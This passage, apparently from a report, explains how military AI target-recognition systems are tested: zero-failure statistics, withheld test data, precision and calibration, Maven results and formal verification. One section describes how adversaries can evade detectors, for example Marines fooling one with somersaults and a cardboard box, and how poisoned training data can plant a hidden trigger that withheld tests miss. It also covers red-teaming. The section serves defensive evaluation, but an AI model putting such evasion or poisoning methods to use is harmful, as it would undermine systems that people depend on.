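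Some later writers read the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject that reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. The reliability testers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. By then, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but this raised doubts about whether the simulation and the software that scores it could be trusted.

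### Road miles and flying hours

The best-known application of the rule is to driverless cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far such cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as American drivers, who were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to do this. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, they would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so a few million miles are enough to test a claim about them.

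One civilian fleet has now nearly covered the shorter distance. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, counted 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That total alone does not settle the question about deaths, because the rule requires a record with no deaths and assumes that neither the vehicle nor the conditions change. It is strong evidence about more frequent events. Waymo's cars had 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or worse per million miles, compared with 0.21 for its benchmark of human drivers.

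No military programme can expect a test record of that size. At 25 miles an hour, Waymo's distance is about 11 million hours of driving. Suppose an army tests 20 drones, flying each for four hours a day, 200 days a year. It would collect 16,000 hours a year, and one year's flying would at best support a claim of less than one failure in about 5,300 hours. Reaching three million hours would take nearly 190 years. The Department of Defense describes operational tests as the most accurate kind, but also as expensive, slow and unable to cover many circumstances.

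Waymo also collects its evidence during normal operation, on the same streets and in the same traffic that the evidence is meant to cover. An army at peace flies over its own training areas, against soldiers playing the enemy. Even a very large number of hours of this flying would not show how well those hours represent a war.

### Trials have to resemble use

The zero-failure rule describes the conditions in which the trials took place. Suppose the drone's network makes errors on 2% of vehicles in clear weather and 30% in snow. In a test where 5% of the vehicles are in snow, the overall error rate is

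0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%

The force then sends the drone to a theatre where 60% of the vehicles are in snow:

0.40 × 2% + 0.60 × 30% = 18.8%

The error rate is more than five times higher because the mix of conditions is different, although the network has not changed and nobody made a mistake in the test. Adding more trials with the same 5% of snow would only make the testers more certain of the wrong error rate.

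If they recorded the two rates separately, they could work out the second figure before deployment. But a test with 1,000 vehicles contains only 50 in snow. If the network gets 15 of those wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate in snow runs from about 18% to 45%. The forecast for the theatre then ranges from roughly 12% to 28%, which is a poor basis for planning. Testers therefore need enough trials in each condition that matters, and the total rises with the number of conditions.

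Civilian results depend on place too. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, however, the cars had a higher rate of police-reportable crashes than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's own figures for Austin through June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The two Austin results cover different periods and kinds of crash, so both can be right, and a reader has to know which is closer to the intended use.

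An enemy might notice that the drone struggles with snow and move its tanks on snowy days. Hard cases would then become more common because the drone handles them badly, and no average from a peacetime sample accounts for that.

### Trials have to be independent

Multiplying 1 − p by itself n times is valid only if the trials are independent. Showing a frozen network the same photograph 299 times counts as 299 trials in the formula but provides only one piece of evidence. Video raises the same problem less obviously, since consecutive frames show the same tank in the same light from nearly the same angle.

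Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry about as much information as the clustered ones:

n(effective) = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of trials in each cluster, and ρ measures how alike the results within a cluster are. It is 0 if results from one flight are no more alike than results from different flights, and 1 if all frames from a flight succeed or fail together. Suppose testers take 30 frames from each of ten flights, and ρ is 0.5. The 300 frames are then equivalent to about 19 independent trials. If the network made no errors, the testers can claim an error rate below about 15%, whereas treating the frames as independent would give 1%. Taking ten frames from each of 30 flights would raise the effective number to about 55 without adding frames to mark. The correction is approximate, particularly when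 there are no failures, but it shows why new flights add more information than extra frames from the same flights.

Testers rarely know ρ in advance, and they can't estimate it from a record with no failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), which doesn't assume that tests are independent, includes an example with driverless cars in which observing some failures lets confidence in a claim grow towards certainty. A plausible explanation for this counterintuitive result is that a record with no failures could come from a reliable system or from hundreds of near-copies of one easy test, and a few scattered failures help an assessor tell which.

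### The system has to stay the same

The p in the formula applies to one version of the system. If engineers retrain the network, the new version has its own p, and on the strictest reading its count of clean trials restarts at zero. Suppose a programme flies ten successive versions of the drone's software, with 200 clean flights each. It may advertise 2,000 flights without a loss, but the version that soldiers will carry has only 200. That is enough to claim that p is below 1.5%, but not below 0.15%, which would take 2,000 clean flights of that version alone.

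Repairing a fault has the same effect. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a bad fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the software. They saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except by running the software for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. Retraining on pictures of netted tanks carries the same risk.

Discarding all the earlier results is usually too strict. Engineers can run the old and new networks on the same 1,000 recorded vehicles. If the new network finds 30 that the old one missed and misses ten that the old one found, it is better on balance, and the engineers can examine the ten losses. They can then argue that some of the earlier evidence still counts. Zhao and colleagues express such arguments mathematically by treating the failure rates before and after a change as two related unknowns. They apply the method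 to a thoroughly retrained component and to a move to another country. How much evidence carries over depends on what the assessor can justify about the relation between the two rates, so the assessor needs a reason to believe that the change did no harm.

### Using what is already known

Bayesian statistics let an assessor count evidence from before the trials. The assessor first states an opinion about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and then updates it with each result. If earlier evidence about the return-home software is worth 200 clean flights, the drone needs only about 100 more to support the 1% claim. But somebody has to defend the figure of 200. If it came from a simulator that leaves out gusts of wind, the drone still needs about 300 clean flights.

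Choosing a complete prior is risky when failures are rare. The prior has to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and few engineers have opinions that detailed. They often pick a mathematically convenient curve, which adds assumptions that nobody has justified. With few or no failures in the data, those assumptions can determine the result.

Conservative Bayesian inference, developed largely at City, University of London, requires the assessor to specify only part of a prior. In the version Zhao and colleagues describe, the assessor states one belief, such as being 80% confident that the drone gets lost on no more than one flight in 1,000. Many priors fit that belief. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after the test, so the conclusion holds for all of them.

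For a test without failures, the worst case has a simple form. With probability θ, the drone only just meets the engineers' target ε. Otherwise it is only just worse than the claimed limit p, which makes it as hard as possible to catch. After n clean flights, the confidence in the claim is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The table applies this to the drone, with a target of 0.1%, a claim of 1% and a required confidence of 95%.

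| Confidence before the trials that the drone meets the target | Clean flights needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |

An assessor who starts out only 50% confident needs more than the 299 flights the ordinary rule requires. One who starts out 90% confident needs about a quarter as many, and one who is already 95% confident needs none. The method shows how much of the final confidence came from work done before the first flight, but it does not create evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the mileage required for driverless cars to a feasible level.

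A single failure greatly increases the number of flights this method requires. Suppose the assessor also states that no drone of this type could get lost less than once in a million flights, because motors sometimes break. In the worst case, a drone that meets the target would get lost only that rarely, so a loss would be very strong evidence that the drone doesn't meet it. With 80% initial confidence, one loss raises the requirement from 173 flights to 1,073, whereas the ordinary rule requires 473 flights after one loss.

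A learned function's design offers little evidence to justify high initial confidence, so Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on simple safety subsystems that do not use learning, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop. The drone's return-home software could serve this purpose, but the vehicle-marking network has no comparable subsystem.

Confidence also depends on how detailed the failure records are. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that coarse records can produce dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors use them cautiously. They studied logs that show when a classifier failed but not how. For the drone, such a log might show four errors without showing whether they were missed tanks or false alarms.

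Recording the type of error can be difficult. If a safety monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The problem is harder for the corporal's company. If its artillery shells a wood because the network marked a tank there, nobody may ever find out whether the tank existed.

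A force can also build confidence in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work that ties each stage of deployment to a conservative forecast for a limited period ahead. The drone might first fly only where a second observer watches the same ground, and each month without a failure would justify a somewhat riskier use. This limits the harm while evidence is scarce, but it requires commanders to restrict a system they may want at once.

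### Choosing trials more carefully

Testers can also get more information from each trial by using designed experiments, in which they vary several conditions together according to a plan. Designed experiments are among the "scientific test and analysis techniques" that the Department of Defense's regulations require programmes to use. The department's 2025 guidebook applies these techniques to autonomous systems.

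Suppose the testers have 160 vehicles and want to measure the effects of haze, woodland, altitude and movement. If they start from a standard setting and change one condition at a time, they have five settings with 32 vehicles in each, and every comparison is between two groups of 32. If they instead put ten vehicles in each of the 16 combinations of conditions, they can use all 160 in every comparison, first comparing 80 with haze to 80 without, then 80 in woodland to 80 in the open, and so on. The second plan can also show that haze does little harm over fields but a lot over woods, which the first would miss.

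Testers can save more flights by flying only half of the combinations, but some results will be ambiguous. In the usual half-plan for four conditions, the joint effect of haze and woodland cannot be told apart from the joint effect of altitude and movement. An engineer has to judge which explanation is more likely or run more flights.

When there are many conditions, combinatorial testing can cover every pair of settings with few tests. The Department's 18 weather and terrain factors, with three settings each, allow 387 million possible tests, but roughly 20 well-chosen ones can include every pair at least once. This finds faults that two conditions cause together efficiently, but it can miss a fault that requires three, and it doesn't measure how often faults will occur. It also suits conventional code better than neural networks, because a network that recognises one tank under netting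 in snow may miss another in the same conditions. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), written for the Pentagon's operational test office, includes work on a tool for exploring how well data cover the possible conditions.

The guidebook recommends starting with large batches of cheap tests on single components, mostly in simulation, and using the results to choose a few expensive live trials. It advises testers to skip conditions where they already know the system will fail or easily succeed, since those trials teach them little. This is sensible for finding a system's limits, but it conflicts with the first condition of the zero-failure rule, because trials chosen for difficulty don't resemble use. Their raw failure rate will usually be higher than the rate in use. Testers therefore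 have to weight each result by how common its conditions are in the theatre, which again requires them to forecast conditions such as snow.

In sequential testing, testers look at the results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is clear enough. Suppose they would accept a network that misses 5% of vehicles and reject one that misses 15%, with a 5% risk of error either way. They track how many times more likely the results so far are under the 15% rate than under the 5% rate. This ratio starts at 1. Each miss multiplies it by 3 (15% divided by 5%), and each vehicle found multiplies it by about 0.89 (85% divided by 95%). The testers reject the network if the ratio reaches 19 and accept it if the ratio falls to 1/19. They would therefore reject a network that misses the first three vehicles and accept one that finds the first 27. On average, the test takes a little over 50 vehicles for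 a network that misses 5% and about 40 for one that misses 15%, while a test of fixed size would need about 95.

The saving makes planning harder, because nobody knows how long the test will last, and a network whose failure rate lies between the two rates can keep it going for a long time. The testers also have to fix their stopping rule before they begin. Suppose a programme plans 299 flights without a loss, loses one drone, and then continues to 473 flights because the table allows one failure at that number. If 1% of flights end in a lost drone, the system now has two ways to pass and a 7.6% chance of passing, although the testers will report 5%.

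## What tests on data withheld from developers show

The cheapest way to test the drone's network is to run it on recorded images whose contents are already known. A computer can score its answers on thousands of images overnight, for far less than a day on a test range costs. But the score means little if the developers could prepare for those particular images. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, divides the data into four sets and withholds one from the developers entirely.

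### Four sets of data

Developers fit the network's weights to the training dataset. They use the validation dataset to check the network's progress and to choose settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers. "Validation" here does not mean validation of the whole system. After training, developers and government testers both run the network on a shared test dataset, so that they judge it on the same images. The testers then run it on the independent test dataset, which only they hold.

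| Dataset | Where it comes from | Who can see it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Real data, synthetic data or both | Developers and testers | Fit the weights |
| Validation | Same population as the training data | Developers and testers | Check learning and choose settings |
| Test | May be the same population again | Developers and testers | Find what the finished model can and cannot do |
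| Independent test | Planning scenarios, with familiar and unfamiliar cases | Testers only | Judge performance in operational conditions |

The programme manager must give testers the developers' data and trained models, but developers do not get access to the test data. The Department of Defense forbids anyone to use the training data to evaluate operational performance. The manager and the test organisations also appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test data.

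Withholding test data matters even when developers are honest. Suppose they train 20 versions of the drone's network, each with a true detection rate of 85%, and score them all on the same 200 test vehicles. Chance alone will typically move each score up or down by about 2.5 percentage points. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best of the 20 will typically score about 90%, and the developers will choose it. On images that weren't used to choose it, it will score about 85%. Versions trained on the same pictures tend to make similar errors, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

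The independent set must have no "common instance" with the other three. Taken literally, that rule is too weak for video. Engineers could put every even-numbered frame of a flight in the training set and every odd-numbered frame in the independent set. No image would appear in both, but almost every test image would be nearly identical to a training image taken a fraction of a second earlier. Testers need to keep all the footage from each flight, and preferably from each location, in the same set.

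The independent set also becomes less useful if testers show the developers which images the network got wrong. The developers can then add similar images to the training data, and the next score will partly reflect those additions. The Department wants the set to grow over time, which helps only if testers don't share the new images with developers. Civilian testers are adopting the same approach. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a platform that will grade models on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

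### Unfamiliar cases and enough of them

A withheld set that resembles the training data shows only whether the network learned something more general than the pictures it trained on. In war, the network will also encounter things that were not in those pictures. The Department of Defense therefore requires the independent set to include new kinds of examples, to show how well the model handles changing conditions, and to account for spurious or erroneous inputs. For the drone, testers might add snow, a vehicle type missing from the training data, and frames from a camera with mud on its lens.

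Testers should report results on unfamiliar images separately. Nobody knows how often such images will turn up in use, so an overall score that includes them depends mostly on how many the testers happened to include. The tests also cover only the cases the testers thought of, and an enemy may think of others.

Whether the data are adequate depends on more than sample size. The manual leaves test organisations to define their own criteria, but suggests two kinds of measure. One measures how far the test data differ from the training data. The other identifies combinations of features that are present in the test data but missing from the operational environment, or the reverse.

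Measuring how closely a test set matches the operational environment is more useful than measuring how much it differs from the training data. It would reveal, for example, that a drone's test set had plenty of snow and plenty of woodland but no snowy woodland, which the other measure could miss. Irrelevant images would also score well on difference from the training data. The match with the operational environment is harder to measure, however, because testers need a description of a theatre that the force may not have entered yet. The manual sets no pass mark for either measure.

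### Systems the manual leaves out

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which every training example comes with a correct answer. It explicitly excludes generative AI, such as language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which sequences of choices reach a goal. The Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, promised to update the manual when test procedures for these methods matured. In July 2026 the department's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed the version of 9 December 2024 with no changes.

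There is a good technical reason for the exclusion. Testers can label a picture in advance as containing a tank or not. But a drone that has learned to choose its own route has no single correct turn at each moment, and every turn changes what its camera sees next, so a fixed set of recorded images cannot test it. A language model asked for a plan can give many acceptable answers, and somebody has to judge each one. The exclusion is not complete, however, because the manual requires test plans to account for "hallucinations", which it defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

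General rules on operational testing still apply to the excluded systems. Guidebooks give more specific help. According to a briefing from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, they explain how to carry out the requirements set in manuals. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) describes reinforcement learning and language models, but leaves the emerging problems of testing generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to future releases. The department's separate guidebook on autonomous systems does not help with a language model that only advises a commander.

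This leaves a gap for equipment already in service. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, generative AI is one of the six baseline capabilities of Maven Smart System, the software that many American headquarters use to find and manage targets. For its October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO examined uses of AI including agents and automatic target recognition.

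### Recall, precision and rare targets

The manual requires programmes to plan for measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all the network's answers that are correct. Recall is the share of real vehicles that it finds. Precision is the share of its alerts that are right:

recall = vehicles found / all vehicles present

precision = correct alerts / all alerts

Suppose the drone's network has a recall of 90% and raises a false alarm on 1% of images without a vehicle, and that only one in a thousand images of the farmland where the company is operating contains an armoured vehicle.

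| Out of 100,000 images | Network raises an alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No vehicle | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts are right, a precision of about 8%. Empty images are so common that even a small error rate on them produces far more alerts than the vehicles do. In general, if a share π of the images contain a vehicle, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate,

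precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Accuracy does not reveal the problem. The network gives the right answer for 98,991 of the 100,000 images, or 99%, but a program that never raised an alert would be right for 99.9% of them.

A test set can also hide low precision, because tanks are rare and testers often collect extra pictures of them. If half of a 1,000-image test set contains vehicles, the same network produces 450 correct alerts and five false ones, so its precision is 99% instead of 8%, though the network has not changed. Recall and the false-alarm rate can carry over from the test to the theatre if the vehicles and the empty fields look much the same in both places, but precision carries over only if vehicles are also equally common. A report that gives precision without the share of images containing vehicles is therefore close to useless for planning.

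Whether it is good enough for 8% of alerts to be correct depends on how they are used. If the network examines one image a second, an hour's flight produces about 36 false alerts and three correct ones. The corporal can look at 39 pictures in an hour but not at 3,600, so the network may save her a great deal of work. Firing artillery at everything it flags, however, would be indefensible. To make half the alerts correct at the same recall, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.09%.

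### What a confidence score means

If the tablet displays a box's score as 0.95, the corporal may read it as a 95% chance of a tank. It has that meaning only if the scores are calibrated, so that about 95% of the boxes scoring 0.95 are correct. Testers check this by grouping boxes with similar scores and counting how many are right. For example:

| Average score | Number of boxes | Share that are correct |
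|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 200 | 50% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 70% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 90% |

The scores are too high in every group. The average gap, weighted by the number of boxes, is 0.2 × 15 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 5, or 8.5 percentage points. Engineers can often shrink such a gap without retraining the network. A common method converts each score *s* to log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), divides by a constant and converts the result back. With a constant of 1.5, the three scores become about 0.60, 0.72 and 0.88, and the average gap falls below four points. The method brings the scores closer to the network's actual accuracy, but it keeps the boxes in the same order, so the network gets no better at telling a tank from a tractor.

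The correction holds only for data like those used to derive it. Suppose the scores are perfectly calibrated on the test set in which half the images contain a vehicle. A score of 0.99 on that set means odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a vehicle. Over farmland where vehicles appear in one image in a thousand, the odds for the same score fall to 99 to 999, a 9% chance. Engineers can allow for this if they know how common vehicles are, but their estimate would be wrong if an enemy brigade had just moved in.

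Calibration can fail much more badly when the images change. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experiment with a program for recognising missiles. The program performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. On data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right perhaps 25% of the time, yet Simpson said its confidence was 90%. Defense One reported the case in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The 90% is sometimes wrongly repeated as the program's score in the first test.

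The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the experiment does not show which change caused the poor performance. Simpson also did not say how many images were involved. The case is still a clear warning about withheld data, because the system would have scored well on unseen oblique pictures however carefully the testers guarded them. Simpson blamed the training data. Armed forces often have many images from one viewpoint and few from any other, and pictures of an enemy's missiles are harder to collect than pictures of pedestrians.

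### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

The missile program had no way to withhold a result. An ordinary classifier scores every image, and it can give a high score even to one unlike anything in its training data. Engineers can add a check that estimates whether a new image resembles the training data. Some checks compare the network's internal response to the new image with its responses to training images. Others run several separately trained networks and treat conflicting outputs as a warning.

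Testers can evaluate such a check in the same way as the network, and rare cases cause the same problem. Suppose the check catches 95% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If one image in a hundred is unfamiliar, only about one warning in six is right. When snow starts to fall, nearly every image becomes unfamiliar, so nearly every warning is right. The check is therefore better at detecting a change in conditions than at judging a single image, so it makes sense to count warnings over several minutes. The Department of Defense requires testers to support the timely detection of "data drift", meaning gradual or sudden change of this kind.

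The 95% figure applies only to the unfamiliar images that testers supplied. Snow is easy to detect because it changes the whole image, but a new turret on a tank changes only a few dozen pixels, so the check may accept the image as familiar while the network misses the tank.

### Results from military systems

Military target recognition had trouble with changed conditions long before neural networks. Programs of the 1980s and 1990s were sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain, according to *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. The best-documented newer program is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically.

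Early accounts of Maven's accuracy differ. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week into its first combat trials, the software could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. But Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's history of the programme, reports that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. The special operators who first received it in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it. The accounts may describe different weeks or versions, but both could be true of one version. If the 80% was recall, or was measured on footage full of people and vehicles, more than half the alerts could still have been false over emptier ground.

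A test described in October 2021 compared the software with people. Analysts were searching satellite images for targets. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led AI-enabled targeting for the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, gave these results, which come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI*:

| Who did the search | Reported result |
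|---|---|
| AI alone | 44% precision |
| Analysts alone | About 85% precision |
| AI showing analysts where to look | Over 95% |

The time needed fell from more than 320 minutes to about an hour, because analysts no longer had to search 700 square kilometres of imagery themselves. The combined result is plausible, since an algorithm that is wrong in more than half of its alerts can still narrow the search, and a trained person can quickly reject a bad suggestion. But O'Callaghan did not give the number of images or targets, or explain how the correct answers were established. Precision also leaves out missed targets. If analysts looked only where the software pointed, they could have reached 95% precision without ever looking at a battery that the software had missed.

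All of those results predate 2025 and describe software that the military has since replaced or retrained. For instance, Manson recounts in an interview that Maven's models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022, and that engineers retrained them overnight on new images (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*).

Recent public figures mostly concern speed. Defense One (2025) reported that the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which ran Maven's image recognition, said the time between an object appearing and being detected had fallen by 80%. The agency has also begun to accredit image models against formal criteria for accuracy, reliability and security, recording the results on a standard "model card". It had accredited two models by mid-2025, one of them within Maven, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands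 Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. Accreditation is welcome, but outsiders need the error rates and test conditions on the card to judge its value.

The evidence on recognition aboard drones is less encouraging. Bateman and Manson discuss an effort to move Maven's algorithms from satellite images to drones that would look for Chinese warships. The algorithms sometimes recognised a destroyer, and in summer 2025 the team showed this to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Manson nevertheless concluded that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on these drones. She attributed much of this to late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting the software to many different aircraft, problems that a test on recorded images would not reveal.

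There is even less public evidence on systems that propose plans. In a US Air Force experiment in 2025, AI produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but some of them were wrong, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The general who described the results said people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also reports bad or nonsensical suggestions. Judging the benefit of the speed-up requires also measuring how long the checking takes.

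### Interference by an enemy

The Department of Defense requires live-fire testing to include attacks on the AI itself. In evasion, the enemy deceives the system while it is operating, for example with a disguise or decoy. In data poisoning, someone tampers with the data that developers use to train or test the system. An enemy may also query a system repeatedly to learn how it responds, or try to extract information from it.

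Testers need to summarise results differently when an enemy may use deception. Suppose the drone's network finds 90% of undisguised vehicles, 80% of those with one kind of disguise and 30% of those with another. The average is 67%, but an enemy who discovers the second disguise will use it on every vehicle, so the figure that matters to the company is then 30%. That figure holds only for the disguises that testers tried, so their report should also state how much the people playing the enemy knew about the network and how long they had to find ways to deceive it.

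Those people do not need to be specialists. Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a trial in which engineers working with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, spent six days teaching a detector to spot Marines who walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it unseen. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two shuffled along under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The detector caught none of the eight. Testing it on withheld pictures of walking Marines would not have revealed this weakness, because the engineers had never recorded the movements and shapes that defeated it.

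Poisoning is harder to find with withheld data. A tampered network may work normally on every image except those that contain a feature the enemy chose in advance. If no image in the independent test set contains that feature, the network will score as well as an untampered one. If the testers took their data from the same compromised source, the test answers may also be wrong. Part of the defence is therefore to keep records of where each image came from and who has handled it. The manual asks for the history and pedigree of the training data, and developers and testers would do well to use separate sources.

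Programmes need a red team, a group whose job is to attack systems in this way. DARPA launched SABER in 2025 to build one for AI-enabled battlefield systems and to assess those systems under realistic attack. Its launch documents describe the team's task and the methods it should develop, but contain no failure rates. Results from such a team would be more informative than a score on clean images, but they would still depend on the attackers' skill, and a system that withstood one team might fail against another.

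### From a score to a mission

A score on withheld data gives each image or vehicle equal weight. To a company of soldiers, one hidden tank covering the road may matter more than nine parked in the open, but a network that finds only those nine still scores 90%. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance, and recommends revising them as programme staff learn more.

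Errors in the test set's answers may also inflate the network's score. Somebody looked at each image and marked the vehicles. If that person missed a well-camouflaged tank, the test data record an empty wood, and a network that also misses the tank is marked correct. The hardest cases can disappear from the test in this way. Testers can avoid this by placing vehicles themselves and logging their positions, but that is expensive and seldom possible with the enemy's newest equipment.

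The network that testers scored sometimes differs from the one that flies, because engineers often compress networks to run on small onboard processors. Compression can change a network's answers near the decision threshold. The Department of Defense therefore tells testers to consider the effects of compression or conversion, and to evaluate the model together with the rest of the system and the people who use it.

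The testing framework of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) makes the same division. Its four focus areas, which the Department of Defense includes in its February 2025 guidebook, are the AI model, its integration into a system, its use by people, and operational testing. Withheld images provide evidence mainly about the model. They can also provide some evidence about integration if testers run them through the drone's own processor and radio link and time how long each box takes to reach the tablet. To test the other two areas, testers need soldiers with a mission to carry out.

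## What mathematical proof and runtime safeguards can guarantee

Tests on recorded images cover only the inputs that testers collected, but two other methods aim to cover untested inputs as well. Engineers can sometimes prove that a network gives an acceptable output for every input in a defined set. They can also build a simple, checked safeguard around the network to limit the harm when its output is wrong.

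### What a proof about a network rules out

Formal verification uses mathematical analysis to prove that a system has a stated property, or to show that it doesn't. For a neural network with frozen weights, engineers define a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. A program known as a verifier then tries to establish that

f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X

where f is the calculation the network performs.

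Suppose a drone's network gives a tank in one photograph a score of 0.8. A proof could show that the tank still scores at least 0.6 in every image that differs from the photograph by at most 1/255 of the brightness range at any pixel. Unlike tests with random noise, such a proof would rule out an attack on that photograph in which changes this small to a million pixels make the tank's box disappear.

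The proof covers only the images in X, which don't include the next photograph or the same tank under a camouflage net. The company would like a proof that the network marks every tank in every picture, but nobody can define the set of images that such a proof would have to cover.

The verifier may find a counterexample instead of a proof, meaning an input in X whose output is outside Y. It may also run out of time without finding either.

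### Why proof gets expensive

Many networks consist largely of units that add up their inputs and replace a negative total with zero. Once a verifier has determined whether a unit's total is negative, the unit's behaviour is simple. Verification is difficult because the sign may differ from one input in X to another.

When a verifier's bounds on a network's output are too loose to prove a property, it can split the input range and check each part separately. Suppose a toy network computes y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) for x between 0 and 2, and engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The verifier starts by bounding each term. The first is at most 2 and the second is at least 0, so y is at most 2, which is too loose. It then splits the range at x = 1. From 0 to 1, the second term is zero and y = x, which is at most 1. From 1 to 2, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. This proves that y stays below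 1.5 over the whole range.

This network needed one split. With n undecided units there can be 2ⁿ cases, and for 300 units that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers rarely need to check anywhere near that many, because they calculate tighter bounds that settle many cases at once. The computation required still tends to rise steeply with the size of the network, and also with the size of X, because a wider range of inputs leaves more units undecided.

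### From collision avoidance to photographs

The best-known test case for formal verification of neural networks is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks for it, each with 300 units. Each network takes five numbers that describe an encounter, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. One property to verify is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and closing. ACAS Xu suits formal verification unusually well because the networks have few inputs and engineers can write down what a safe answer is.

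When researchers first tried to verify these networks, some proofs took seconds, some took days and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools have now settled all 186 combinations of network and property, each within a 116-second limit. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. Each counterexample gives engineers a specific encounter to examine. But the proofs apply only to the networks. They assume that the five numbers are correct and do not establish that a series of advisories will keep two aircraft apart.

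The competition also shows what else is within reach. These are the best tool's results on five sets of problems:

| Property | Weights in the network | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice is acceptable (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| A learned controller keeps a simplified quadcopter stable | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| An estimate of an aircraft part's remaining life behaves sensibly | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
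| A tiny camera movement does not change an object's class | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small pixel changes do not alter a photograph's class | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

A success rate can be high because the property being proved is weak. The camera movements in the fourth row are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, which a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers in less than a millionth of a second. The 80% settled in the last row understates what the tools can do, because the designers had removed the photographs that a basic method could verify.

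Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One such network classified 84% of unaltered test images correctly, and a leading verifier could prove that 66% of the answers would stay correct under any change of up to 2/255 to each pixel. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%. Both networks were tested on small images with only ten classes.

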